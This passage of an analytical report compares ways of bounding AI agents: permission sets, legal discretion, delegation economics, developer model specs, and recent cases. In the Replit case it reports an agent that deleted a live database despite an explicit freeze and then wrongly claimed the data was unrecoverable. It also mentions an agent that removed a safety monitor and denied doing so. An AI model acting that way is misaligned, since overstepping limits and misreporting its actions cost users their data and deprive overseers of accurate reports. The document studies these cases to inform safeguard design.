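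| Safin and Balta | The user's role, and the reach of the agent's actions | Partly, for the same reason |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the agent can do, and what it may do | Yes |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) is the 2026 proposal closest to the IHMC account. It describes authority in several dimensions, including permitted actions, spending limits, required approvals and obligations. One state of authority counts as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. If a change narrows some limits and widens others, the states before and after it are incomparable. An agent that gained permission to drive at night along with two new duties would therefore have a different authority, neither larger nor smaller. Jung and colleagues would describe it the same way.

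Shajari adds that permission should depend on current evidence that the agent is fit to use it. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent works well in calm markets. When prices start to swing wildly, those tests no longer apply, and the software reduces the agent's trading limit without anyone editing a policy. The software gives each change in authority a new number. If the agent obtained approval for an order under number 41 and the order is still queued when number 42 takes effect, the software rejects it and requires a new approval.

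The timing matters because permission and power differ. Once a broker executes the old order, the trade is likely to be binding even though the agent no longer had permission to make it. Shajari tested the rejection of outdated orders only with a simulated broker, and the guarantee depends on checking orders at the point where they take effect.

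## What the account leaves out: judgment within permitted bounds

Suppose a rover keeps every rule and meets every duty, but spends the whole day taking forty photographs of one dull boulder. Any geologist would prefer a second rover that has the same IHMC sets but photographs an unusual layered rock and then drives to a ridge to look for more.

The rovers differ in judgment, which is how an agent chooses among its discretionary actions. The sets show which choices are open to an agent, but not what would make one better than another.

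### A deliberate omission

In a 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy, Bradshaw and colleagues deliberately excluded judgment from their account and left the decision to take the initiative to the agent's own reasoning. For example, a policy can permit a robot to offer help without being ordered to, but the robot has to work out whether it is a good moment to do so.

This division has practical advantages. Someone who writes policies for a rover doesn't need to know what makes a rock interesting, and the geologist who helps program the rover doesn't need to know which areas other teams have closed. A guard can also check whether an agent is about to enter a closed area, but it could hardly check whether the agent has chosen wisely among the open ones.

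In a paper on trust, the group linked an agent's bounds to people's opinion of it: the better they think of the agent, the wider the bounds they set, much as the Navy project's operator could let robots identify more objects as confidence in them grew. People therefore consider an agent's judgment before they write the policies, but the policies don't record what they concluded. A twenty-metre driving limit might mean that the controllers distrust the rover's choice of route, or that they trust it and the ground is full of holes. A new controller who reads only the policies can't tell which, and so doesn't know what evidence would justify raising the limit.

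### Discretion in law

Police officers, prosecutors and judges also work within limits that leave them a choice. The American law professor Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1969 that a public officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave the officer free to choose among possible courses of action or inaction. A police officer who stops a speeding driver has discretion in this sense if the officer may issue a fine, give a warning or do nothing.

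Davis's definition closely matches the set of discretionary actions. An action is discretionary for the rover only if the rover may also leave it undone, just as Davis counted inaction among an officer's choices. Davis also specified *effective* limits. A speed limit that nobody enforces leaves drivers about as free as before, and a policy that no guard enforces leaves a badly written agent about as free as it would be without the policy.

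Another legal scholar, Roscoe Pound, had defined discretion in 1960 as an authority to act according to an official's "own considered judgment and conscience". Davis's definition mentions neither judgment nor conscience. It therefore better describes how much power officials have, because a prosecutor who drops a case out of laziness uses the same freedom as one who has weighed the evidence. But it omits what Pound thought the freedom was for, and so does the IHMC account.

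Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it, the restrictions that some authority has imposed. This could almost describe the IHMC diagram, but Dworkin also distinguished several things that people mean when they say that someone has discretion.

If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol, the sergeant has to decide what counts as experience and who has the most. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense, because the order sets a standard but applying it takes judgment. He also used "weak" for officials whose decisions nobody can overrule, even if they are wrong, such as an umpire deciding whether a runner beat the ball to the base. If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to take any five soldiers, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense,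 because the order sets no standard for the choice. Picking five soldiers with broken boots would then be careless, but it wouldn't disobey the order.

An agent that stays within its permissions usually has only weak discretion, because the tasks people give it come with standards. When controllers ask a rover for "some soil from the crater", a case of open delegation, they want soil that will teach them something. A rover that scoops dust out of its own wheel tracks has done the job badly, even though every movement was permitted. Similarly, Tambe's Friday made a mistake when it cancelled the meeting with the division director, although nothing forbade it to do so. Strong discretion remains for choices that nobody has a view about, such as which of two identical charging points to use.

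The IHMC diagram puts all these choices in the same region. A policy writer could try to separate them by turning the standard into an obligation, such as "photograph the most informative rock", but the rover would still have to work out which rock that is. A guard can check that the rover took a photograph, but not that it picked the right rock, so meeting the obligation depends on the rover's judgment.

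Davis wanted officials to lose any discretion they didn't need, and proposed to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its boundaries. Structuring it means guiding the choices made inside them, for example with published guidelines or a requirement to give reasons. Checking it means having someone else review the decision. KAoS was strong on confining discretion, and its obligations to ask or notify a person allowed some checking. It did much less to structure discretion. TRAC did more, since its supervisors could give advice as well as set requirements.

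### Managers who do the same job differently

*A Model for Understanding Managerial Jobs and Behavior* (Stewart, 1982) divides a manager's job into demands, constraints and choices. Demands are what anyone in the job has to do. Constraints limit what the jobholder can do, and choices are the activities the jobholder can do but doesn't have to. Stewart pictures a core of demands, an outer boundary of constraints and an area of choice in between, much like the nested sets that Bradshaw and colleagues drew twenty years later.

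Her constraints, like Naikar's, don't separate ability from permission. They include a small budget, an old machine, a law and a hostile trade union. Her demands, however, are as strict as obligations. Much of what a job description lists, or a boss considers important, is not a demand, because a manager can neglect it and still keep the job.

Stewart based the model on four studies, with samples of 260, 98, 41 and 86 managers. The researchers used long interviews, diaries and observation, and in one study they watched six pairs of managers, each pair in similar jobs. People in similar jobs did noticeably different work. In a chain of shops, one manager might concentrate on staff, another on displaying goods and a third on administration. In jobs with fewer constraints, managers spent much of their time on different tasks altogether.

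A list of demands and constraints is therefore a poor guide to what a particular manager will do. Stewart concludes that employers who are recruiting should consider which parts of the job a candidate is likely to concentrate on, as well as the candidate's qualifications, and match those likely choices to what the job needs at the time. A shop that keeps losing its staff needs the manager who will spend time with them. Controllers choosing between the two rovers with identical sets could use the same reasoning, but they would need a record of each rover's past choices.

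Stewart also observes that people add limits of their own, through beliefs, fears and gaps in their knowledge. Software agents can too. If a rover's planner never considers the ridge, the rover will never drive there, even though doing so remains performable, permitted and discretionary. Raising its driving limit would not help, and the controllers could not learn the reason from the sets.

Differences in focus can also leave gaps in a team. Four rovers with the same permissions might all photograph rocks while none measures the wind. Stewart recommends looking for such gaps but not necessarily restricting the agents, since their differences bring gains as well as losses.

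Her studies show that people choose differently within the same limits, but they don't show whose choices were better. She notes that an earlier review criticised researchers for ignoring the output of managerial work, yet her own three categories don't include output either.

### How wide the limits should be

Bengt Holmström's economic model links the limits on an agent to the quality of its choices, and it remains the standard starting point for research on delegation without payments. In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal can't observe the circumstances in which the agent will act, so decides in advance which actions to permit. The agent then sees the circumstances and picks its favourite permitted action.

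Anesi and Seidmann (2009) set out the simplest version in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. A number t describes the circumstances and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action to equal t, while the agent wants it to equal t + b, where b is the agent's bias. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the action and t, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

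For a rover, t could be the best speed for the ground it is on, where 0 is a crawl and 1 is the fastest speed that any ground allows. The rover can see the ground, but its controllers can't. Its motors can exceed 1, and its programmers gave slightly too much weight to covering distance, so it always prefers to go b faster than the controllers would like.

If the controllers set no limit, the rover drives at t + b and the loss is always b². If they fix the speed, their best choice is 0.5, the average ideal speed. The expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.0833, whatever the rover's bias b.

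Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that the controllers can do better than either by permitting only speeds from b to 1 − b. The lower limit makes no difference because the rover would never choose a speed below b, so the policy is effectively a speed cap. The best cap equals the average ideal speed over the ground where it slows the rover. A cap of 1 − b slows the rover whenever the ideal speed is between 1 − 2b and 1, and those speeds average 1 − b.

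The expected loss has two parts. On ground where the ideal speed is below 1 − 2b, the rover is too fast by b, and this contributes b²(1 − 2b). On all other ground it drives at the cap, so its error ranges from b too fast to b too slow, which contributes 2b³/3. The total is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

The following table compares the three policies for rovers with different biases.

| Bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with a fixed speed |
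|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is 0.1, the controllers gain a great deal by letting the rover choose and only a little more by capping its speed. At 0.3, an uncapped rover does worse than one with no choice, but a capped rover does better than both. At 0.5, the rover always drives at the cap, so the controllers gain nothing by letting it choose.

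The right cap depends on the rover's bias, b, which describes what the rover is trying to achieve. The IHMC sets don't contain this information. Two rovers with the same motors can drive at the same speeds, and a cap of 0.9 limits both equally. That cap is best for a rover with a bias of 0.1 but too loose for one with a bias of 0.3, whose expected loss is 0.0633 under it and 0.0540 under a cap of 0.7. A cap can also be too strict. If the controllers put the 0.7 cap on the rover with a bias of 0.1, its expected loss is 0.0153, which is worse than with no cap.

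Delegation also becomes more valuable as circumstances become less predictable. With a bias of 0.3, doubling the range of ideal actions raises the principal's gain from delegating with the best limits, compared with fixing the action, from 0.029 to 0.261. This fits space agencies' reasons for wanting autonomous machines in places they knew little about. But Anesi and Seidmann give an example with three possible states in which greater risk makes delegation less valuable.

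The model also predicts that principals will give more discretion to agents whose aims are closer to their own. The evidence comes from politics, where researchers have treated divided government as a sign that legislators and agencies want different things. Anesi and Seidmann report that one 2002 study supports the prediction and another contradicts it. Even consistent results would show only how legislators behave, not whether the limits they set are the best ones.

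A real agent, such as a rover, makes many kinds of decisions, and no one can give its bias in each as a single number. The exact losses therefore matter less than the fact that the best limits change when the agent's aims change, even if its abilities stay the same.

### Agents that know more or less

The right limits also depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a rover with a bias of 0.1 has a broken ground sensor and cannot tell which speed is best. It aims 0.1 above the average, so it always drives at 0.6. A cap of 0.9 never affects it, and its expected loss is 0.0933, so the controllers should fix its speed at 0.5. They should still let a rover with a working sensor choose its speed.

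The rover can still drive at every speed it could before its sensor broke. The IHMC account could count the broken sensor as a missing ability, since ability includes knowledge, but the sets would show the loss only if the software's list included an action such as "assess the ground".

Controllers should always prefer the better-informed agent if it shares their aims, but not necessarily if it doesn't. Suppose a rover has a bias of 0.2 and can tell only whether the ideal speed is in the lower or the upper half of the scale. The controllers permit just two speeds, 0.25 and 0.75. On ground in the lower half, the ideal speed averages 0.25, so the rover would like to drive at 0.45 and chooses 0.25, the closer permitted speed. In the upper half, it would like to drive at 0.95 and chooses 0.75. The expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.0208.

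A fully informed rover with the same bias does worse than the less informed one, with an expected loss of 0.0293 under its best cap. Giving the informed rover the same two speeds would raise its expected loss to 0.0408, because it would choose the faster one whenever the ideal speed was above 0.3. For example, it would drive at 0.75 where the ideal speed was 0.4. The two-speed rule works only on a rover that doesn't know enough to get closer to the speed its bias favors.

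Anesi and Seidmann prove a more general result. With at least four possible states and an intermediate bias, there is always some less informed agent who serves the principal better than the expert. For very small and very large biases in their model, the principal can't gain by appointing a less informed agent.

The two-speed rule also forbids the speeds between 0.25 and 0.75. Controllers who thought of permissions only as outer limits would probably allow them, but the rover would then take 0.45 instead of 0.25 on slow ground. Anesi and Seidmann give a similar example from law. Jurors may be tempted to convict a defendant of a lesser offence when the evidence for the serious charge is unclear, so judges tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. If the evidence rules out manslaughter but leaves murder in doubt, the jury can't settle on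 manslaughter as a compromise.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that an unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. The agent's aims can therefore affect which actions to permit in the middle of the range as well as where the range should end.

### Why more rules cannot replace judgment

An administrator can't avoid these problems by writing policies so detailed that they cover every situation and the agent never needs judgment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives several reasons, drawing on what economists and lawyers have learned about contracts.

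A complete contract would state what each party has to do in every possible circumstance. People can rarely write one. They fail to imagine some circumstances, and trying to think of more isn't worth the effort. Other circumstances matter but are impossible to describe precisely or to prove in court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas are rotten.

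Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this argument to reward functions, which tell a learning agent how valuable each action is in each situation. Policies limit what an agent does without telling it what to value. But they are incomplete for the same reasons, because policy writers also fail to imagine some circumstances, run out of time and care about things that a guard can't verify, such as whether a rock is interesting.

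The best-known illustration, which Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. By the time it starts work, someone has put a vase of water in its path. The robot earns a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the person's contract includes implied terms, which come from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

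A policy against knocking over vases would protect this vase, but not the laptop that someone leaves on the floor the next day. A broader rule to change the surroundings as little as possible seems better, but moving boxes is itself a change. The rule would also sometimes give the wrong answer. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients and the only quick route is past the vase, most people would want the robot to keep going, though they might not if the vase is sacred to those patients.

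An administrator who wrote an exception for each case would still miss others. A rule such as "do no unreasonable damage" covers all of them, but only because it leaves the agent to decide what is unreasonable. Dworkin calls this weak discretion. An agent in an unfamiliar situation therefore has to use judgment whether its rules are specific or general.

Adding rules can even make an agent's choices worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research by Holmström and Milgrom on jobs where only some of the work is easy to measure. Schools that pay teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. The rover's controllers could make the same mistake by requiring forty photographs a day. A guard could count the photographs, but the rover could comply most easily by staying beside the dull boulder.

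Leaving rules incomplete is sometimes sensible. People who expect to learn more later may sign a deliberately incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it. Similarly, administrators can edit KAoS policies while an agent is running to correct what they failed to foresee. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the robot may break the vase before then.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want agents to be able to predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and to count that against an action as a person would. They don't recommend giving an agent a fixed list of a community's norms, because they consider writing one as impossible as writing a complete contract. This is a research proposal, and they call the need for such outside norms a conjecture. Their argument that rules can't cover every situation is much stronger than their evidence for any particular way of giving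 agents the judgment to handle the rest.

### Limits when nobody can assess the agent

Supporters of the IHMC account can accept all this and give the same reply about judgment as about goals. A guard doesn't need to understand an ally's rover to keep it out of a landing area, and any bad choices the rover then makes will happen outside that area.

The delegation model supports this reply. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, studies a principal who is uncertain of the agent's preferences but controls its discretion. In the rover example, suppose the controllers think that a bias of 0.1 and a bias of 0.3 are equally likely. The best single cap is then about 0.78, with an expected loss of 0.033, compared with 0.050 if they set no limit. Knowing the bias and setting the cap to suit it would reduce the expected loss only slightly further, to 0.031.

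The cap also helps if the controllers are badly wrong about the rover. If its bias is actually 1, its expected loss is 1.0 without a limit. With a cap of 0.78, the rover always drives at the cap and its expected loss falls to about 0.16, which is still almost twice the loss from a fixed speed of 0.5.

Limits work best against harm from doing too much. They do little about the rover that spends all day photographing a boulder, because each photograph is harmless and the loss is the work it didn't do. The controllers could require it to visit a new site each day, but it would still choose the site. Limits also work only if the people who set them have some idea which actions are dangerous. That is easy to know for a landing area, but harder for an agent that writes messages, because sending a message can be helpful or disastrous depending on the words.

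Limits designed for an unknown agent also restrict a good one. Under the cap of 0.78, a rover with a bias of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.0108, slightly worse than with no limit. This harm grows when agents differ more. If one rover shares the controllers' aims exactly and another has a bias of 0.5, and the controllers can't tell them apart, the best single cap gives an average loss of 0.054. If they could, they would leave the first unrestricted and fix the speed of the second, and the average loss would fall to 0.042. Assessing an agent's judgment is therefore worth more effort when the possible agents vary widely.

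## Narrower limits or better judgment: the evidence from present AI agents

When a rover spends its day photographing a dull boulder, its controllers can narrow its choices or try to improve how it chooses. For most of the history of software agents, developers improved an agent's choices by programming each kind of task by hand. Now they can train one language model for millions of jobs, including jobs nobody described in advance. This makes improving an agent's general judgment a practical alternative to writing more rules.

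The choice between these remedies matters most when an agent does harm with an action that nothing stopped it from taking.

### Rules and judgment in the developers' documents

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, publish long documents about how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which covers Anthropic's Claude models, compares guiding a model by clear rules with cultivating its judgment. Rules make behaviour predictable, violations easy to identify and the model harder to manipulate. They also don't rely on trusting the model's good sense. But rules miss some situations, and a model that follows them rigidly can do harm where they don't serve their purpose. Judgment copes better with new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate.

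Anthropic generally favours judgment over rules. It thinks rules make the most sense where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. *Claude's new constitution* reserves absolute rules, called hard constraints, for a few especially high-stakes behaviours.

Askell and colleagues give two reasons for this preference. One is that Claude is highly capable, so they want to treat it like an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. The other is that teaching a model even a narrow rule can change its behaviour elsewhere. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this wouldn't benefit them, it might also learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people.

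If Askell and colleagues are right, a rule is more likely to have unintended effects in a trained model than in KAoS. In KAoS, a ban on steep slopes doesn't affect how a rover chooses rocks, because the guard applies the ban and the planner never learns from it. Training a rule into a model could affect choices the rule doesn't cover. Askell and colleagues describe this as their present understanding, and their example illustrates a risk, not a measured effect.

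But they don't rely on judgment alone. They rank not undermining human oversight above being ethical in general, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. A model with bad values might be confident in them, so whether people should be able to stop it can't depend on its own confidence.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides them into hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. A "chain of command" settles conflicts by giving each instruction a level of authority, much as KAoS gave each policy a priority number. A hard rule therefore outranks a user's request for help with making a bomb, but a user who asks the model to make fun of them overrides the default against abuse.

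For unclear cases, the Model Spec lists considerations for the model to weigh. Those on side effects favour actions that are reversible and proportionate to the task, and that won't unpleasantly surprise the user. The model has to balance these against finishing the job quickly. Davis called this structuring discretion, and KAoS did little of it.

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing so much down. It lets people outside the company tell whether an odd behaviour is intended or a mistake, and it lets staff debate specific sentences. Explicit rules also help a model that sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation. A more intelligent model would still need some of these rules, because being more intelligent doesn't determine which trade-offs to make where people's values differ.

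OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults that people can change, although the emphasis on judgment sounds like a move towards Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy. He thinks OpenAI still emphasises principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character, and that this difference may even have grown.

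| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | A few hard constraints | Hard rules that developers and users can't override |
| What guides everything else | The model's overall judgment, with a general order of priorities | Defaults that people can change, and considerations to weigh in unclear cases |
| Main reasons for rules | Severe errors, unreliable judgment and manipulation | Predictability, public scrutiny and the model's limited view of the situation |
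| Main reasons for judgment | Rules miss cases, and unexplained rules may have unwanted effects in training | Instructions can't cover every situation |

The new Model Spec also addresses a problem that Falcone and Castelfranchi raised about helpful contractors. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people need it most, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. Under this approach, Ana's assistant would tell her that the Rome meeting clashes with her daughter's concert, and would switch her to a video call only if she agreed.

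Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects, which bears directly on accidental damage, from the highest level of authority to one where users can explicitly override it. He regrets this, though it may change little in practice, given what users could already do. The change gives users more say over how careful an agent is, including users who don't know what could go wrong.

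### Rules that a model applies to itself

Neither document is a set of policies in the KAoS sense, because the model applies the rules to itself. The IHMC researchers would have called such limits advice. Even a hard constraint works by shaping the model's choices, so the software could still carry out the forbidden action if training failed.

Both companies acknowledge that training sometimes fails. OpenAI released tests with its March 2026 explanation to check how well its models follow the Model Spec, and it reports that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests cover as much of the document as possible, including the quality of ordinary answers, so the scores don't show how often the models broke safety rules. Still, a guard that stopped a robot at the edge of a landing area only 87% of the time would be unacceptable.

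Narrowing an agent's permissions means restricting what the software around the model will carry out. OpenAI also distinguishes the model from the product around it, describing the Model Spec as covering the model and not the whole product, which has other layers of protection. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that work across a user's apps, have several such layers. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works only in the apps the user connects. Users define what a dot can do on its own and can write custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. The connected apps limit what the dot can do, the user's rules limit what it may do, and the check serves as a guard.

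### How often people let an agent proceed alone

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, which lets it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

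Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. The two trends are consistent, because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt, while users who have turned the prompts off have to watch and step in. The latter have moved roughly from level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer waits for approval, to level 7, where it acts and then reports.

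Anthropic describes the shift as users gradually coming to trust the agent, which is a reasonable explanation. But the company also points out that the agent starts with manual approval switched on. Some users may have wanted the agent to be more independent from the beginning and taken a while to change the setting.

People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. To measure growing trust, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record what happened just before each one changed the setting.

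Even a real change of mind about how much to let an agent do may have little to do with the agent's judgment. A programmer who keeps every earlier version of a file can let an agent edit freely, because an error takes only a few minutes to fix. The same programmer might insist on approving every payment. Approval rates that combine easily reversible edits with irreversible ones can't show which kind people trust the agent to make.

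The approval rate for individual requests is just as ambiguous. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts it at 93%. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten would do serious damage. A careful user might refuse those ten and another 60 that were unhelpful. A bored user who refused 70 at random would stop fewer than one of the harmful requests on average. Both users approve 93% of requests, but the careful one provides far more protection. Fitts and his co-authors had the same worry about people who watch automatic equipment.

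The agent can also start an adjustment. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Like Friday, the agent has to judge when a question is worth the delay. The number of questions it asks doesn't show how well it judges, since it could ask about trivial matters and then take a dangerous action without asking.

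Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom for reasons other than its growing ability. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

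In the IHMC account's terms, people permitted less than the agent could perform, which may be wasteful or wise. Anthropic's conclusion rests partly on a comparison with an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that a model could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours. As Anthropic notes, this measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model runs, and a model may do several hours of human work in 45 minutes. The estimate is also evidence about capability, and a model that can finish a long task may still make a bad choice about which files to delete along the way.

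### A coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. According to Lemkin's posts during the project, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It reported that it couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

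When he asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour.

Whether the agent had permission depends on what counts as a policy. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden the change, but only in his conversation with the agent. The database still accepted the command because the agent's access allowed it. In Davis's terms, Lemkin's freeze was not an effective limit, because it worked only if the agent remembered and applied it.

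Several changes could have helped:

| Change | Would it have prevented the loss? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can: give the agent a copy and keep the live database out of its reach | Yes | Someone has to transfer finished changes to the live app |
| May: have separate software block changes to the live database during a freeze | Yes, if it recognises every command that destroys data | It also blocks urgent repairs until someone lifts the freeze |
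| Must: require approval before any irreversible change | Only if something outside the agent enforces it and the user reads the request | More interruptions, and more requests that people approve without reading |
| Must: require a fresh backup before any change | No, but recovery would be quick | Time and storage |
| Judgment: train the agent to respect a freeze | In most cases, perhaps | Research and training, without a guarantee |

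Replit mainly chose narrower limits. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also worked on making backups easier to restore and on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any.

Narrowing the agent's access was the better immediate fix. An agent that is still building an app rarely needs the live data, so the restriction does little to hinder its work, and it protects the data even if the next model is no more careful. The administrator also doesn't have to think of every harmful command, since none can reach the live database.

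The restriction would not have prevented the false report that the data was gone, and neither would any other limit on the database, because the agent has to be free to answer questions. If Lemkin had believed the report, he might have started to rebuild the records by hand. Better judgment and honesty would help, as would a display of available backups that doesn't depend on the agent. The problem has continued since the models of 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. People who rely on a safeguard therefore need to keep both it and its records out of the agent's reach.

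Better judgment can make some restrictions unnecessary. Suppose an agent deletes a company's data in one session out of 2,000, and each deletion costs $50,000. The expected loss is $25 per session. If giving the agent a separate database prevents the deletions but adds $5 of work to each session, the company saves $20 per session on average. With a better model that deletes data only once in 20,000 sessions, the expected loss falls to $2.50, and the separation costs more than it saves. But if the database has no backup and losing it would cost $1 million, the expected loss with the better model is $50 per session. The company should then keep the restriction and also make backups.

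These probabilities are invented, and a company seldom knows the real ones. Confirming a rate of one in 20,000 would take many thousands of sessions, and the figure might not hold for a new version of the model. Checking whether an agent has access to a database takes a minute. Because access is so much easier to check, companies have a reason to prefer restrictions even where good judgment might cost the company less in the long run.

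### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

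The cars kept running on city streets. They had the same sensors, software and engines on 12 November as on 10 November, and could still drive at freeway speed. Only the set of permitted actions had shrunk. Bradshaw and colleagues had this kind of adjustment in mind, although the regulator made it through a permit rather than software.

The ban stops all freeway journeys, although most would never meet a construction closure. It also sends passengers onto slower routes. Human drivers have fewer serious crashes per mile on freeways than on other roads, so if the same is true of Waymo's cars, the detours could add risk.

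A narrower rule that only barred the cars from closed roads would add little, because drivers of any kind already have a duty to stay out of them. A car that failed to recognise the cones and signs would break the new rule just as it broke the old one. A safeguard that relied on the same sensors would miss the closure too.

A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because a map shows which roads are freeways. In general, a limit has to use a distinction that the guard can make reliably. When the harmful action is hard to recognise, people have to forbid a larger class of actions that is easy to recognise, including the harmless actions in that class.

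New duties could cover some of the difference. For example, Waymo could require each car to check an up-to-date list of closures before joining a freeway. The check would catch only listed closures, so road crews would have to report each one promptly, including any they moved during the night. Interdependence matters here as much as it did for the teams Johnson and colleagues studied.

Waymo could also require a car to ask a remote worker about anything that looks like a closure. The harm from waiting, which is central to Scerri and colleagues' model, depends heavily on speed. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in a freeway lane to wait for an answer would be dangerous. On a city street, the same car can usually pull over. This is a plausible reason to leave the street permissions unchanged, even though streets have roadworks too.

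Better judgment, including better recognition of closures and police manoeuvres, would remove the danger with the least disruption to passengers. But the DMV had some evidence against waiting for it, and a wide ban is easier to defend when a targeted correction has failed. Paoletto reports that the department found cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state.

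KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. The regulator is therefore using the two remedies in sequence. It has narrowed the permission and will restore it once the driving improves. Somebody still has to decide what evidence of improvement is enough.

The restriction makes some of that evidence harder to collect. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction applies to Waymo's permit for driverless testing as well as its permit to carry the public. Waymo would have to rely on simulation, closed tracks or cars with a person at the wheel, none of which reproduces a driverless car meeting a real closure at night. An agent can't show good judgment in a choice it is no longer allowed to make, so a regulator that wants to restore a permission needs to leave some way to test the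 agent's judgment.

Waymo also limited itself by stopping freeway rides in every area where its cars had used freeways, although California's order had no force in Arizona, Florida or Texas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those areas as Phoenix, Miami, Austin, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The same software drives in every city, so a fault that appeared near San Francisco might appear in Phoenix too. Waymo can lift the limits outside California whenever it chooses, but it needs the DMV's agreement to lift the one inside the state.

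### Varying permissions and instructions separately

None of these cases separates the effect of narrower limits from that of better judgment. Replit changed its agent's access, its backups and its modes of working in the same period. California's ban would stop driverless cars from entering freeway closures whether or not Waymo's software improved. Claude Code's users changed their settings while Anthropic was changing the model.

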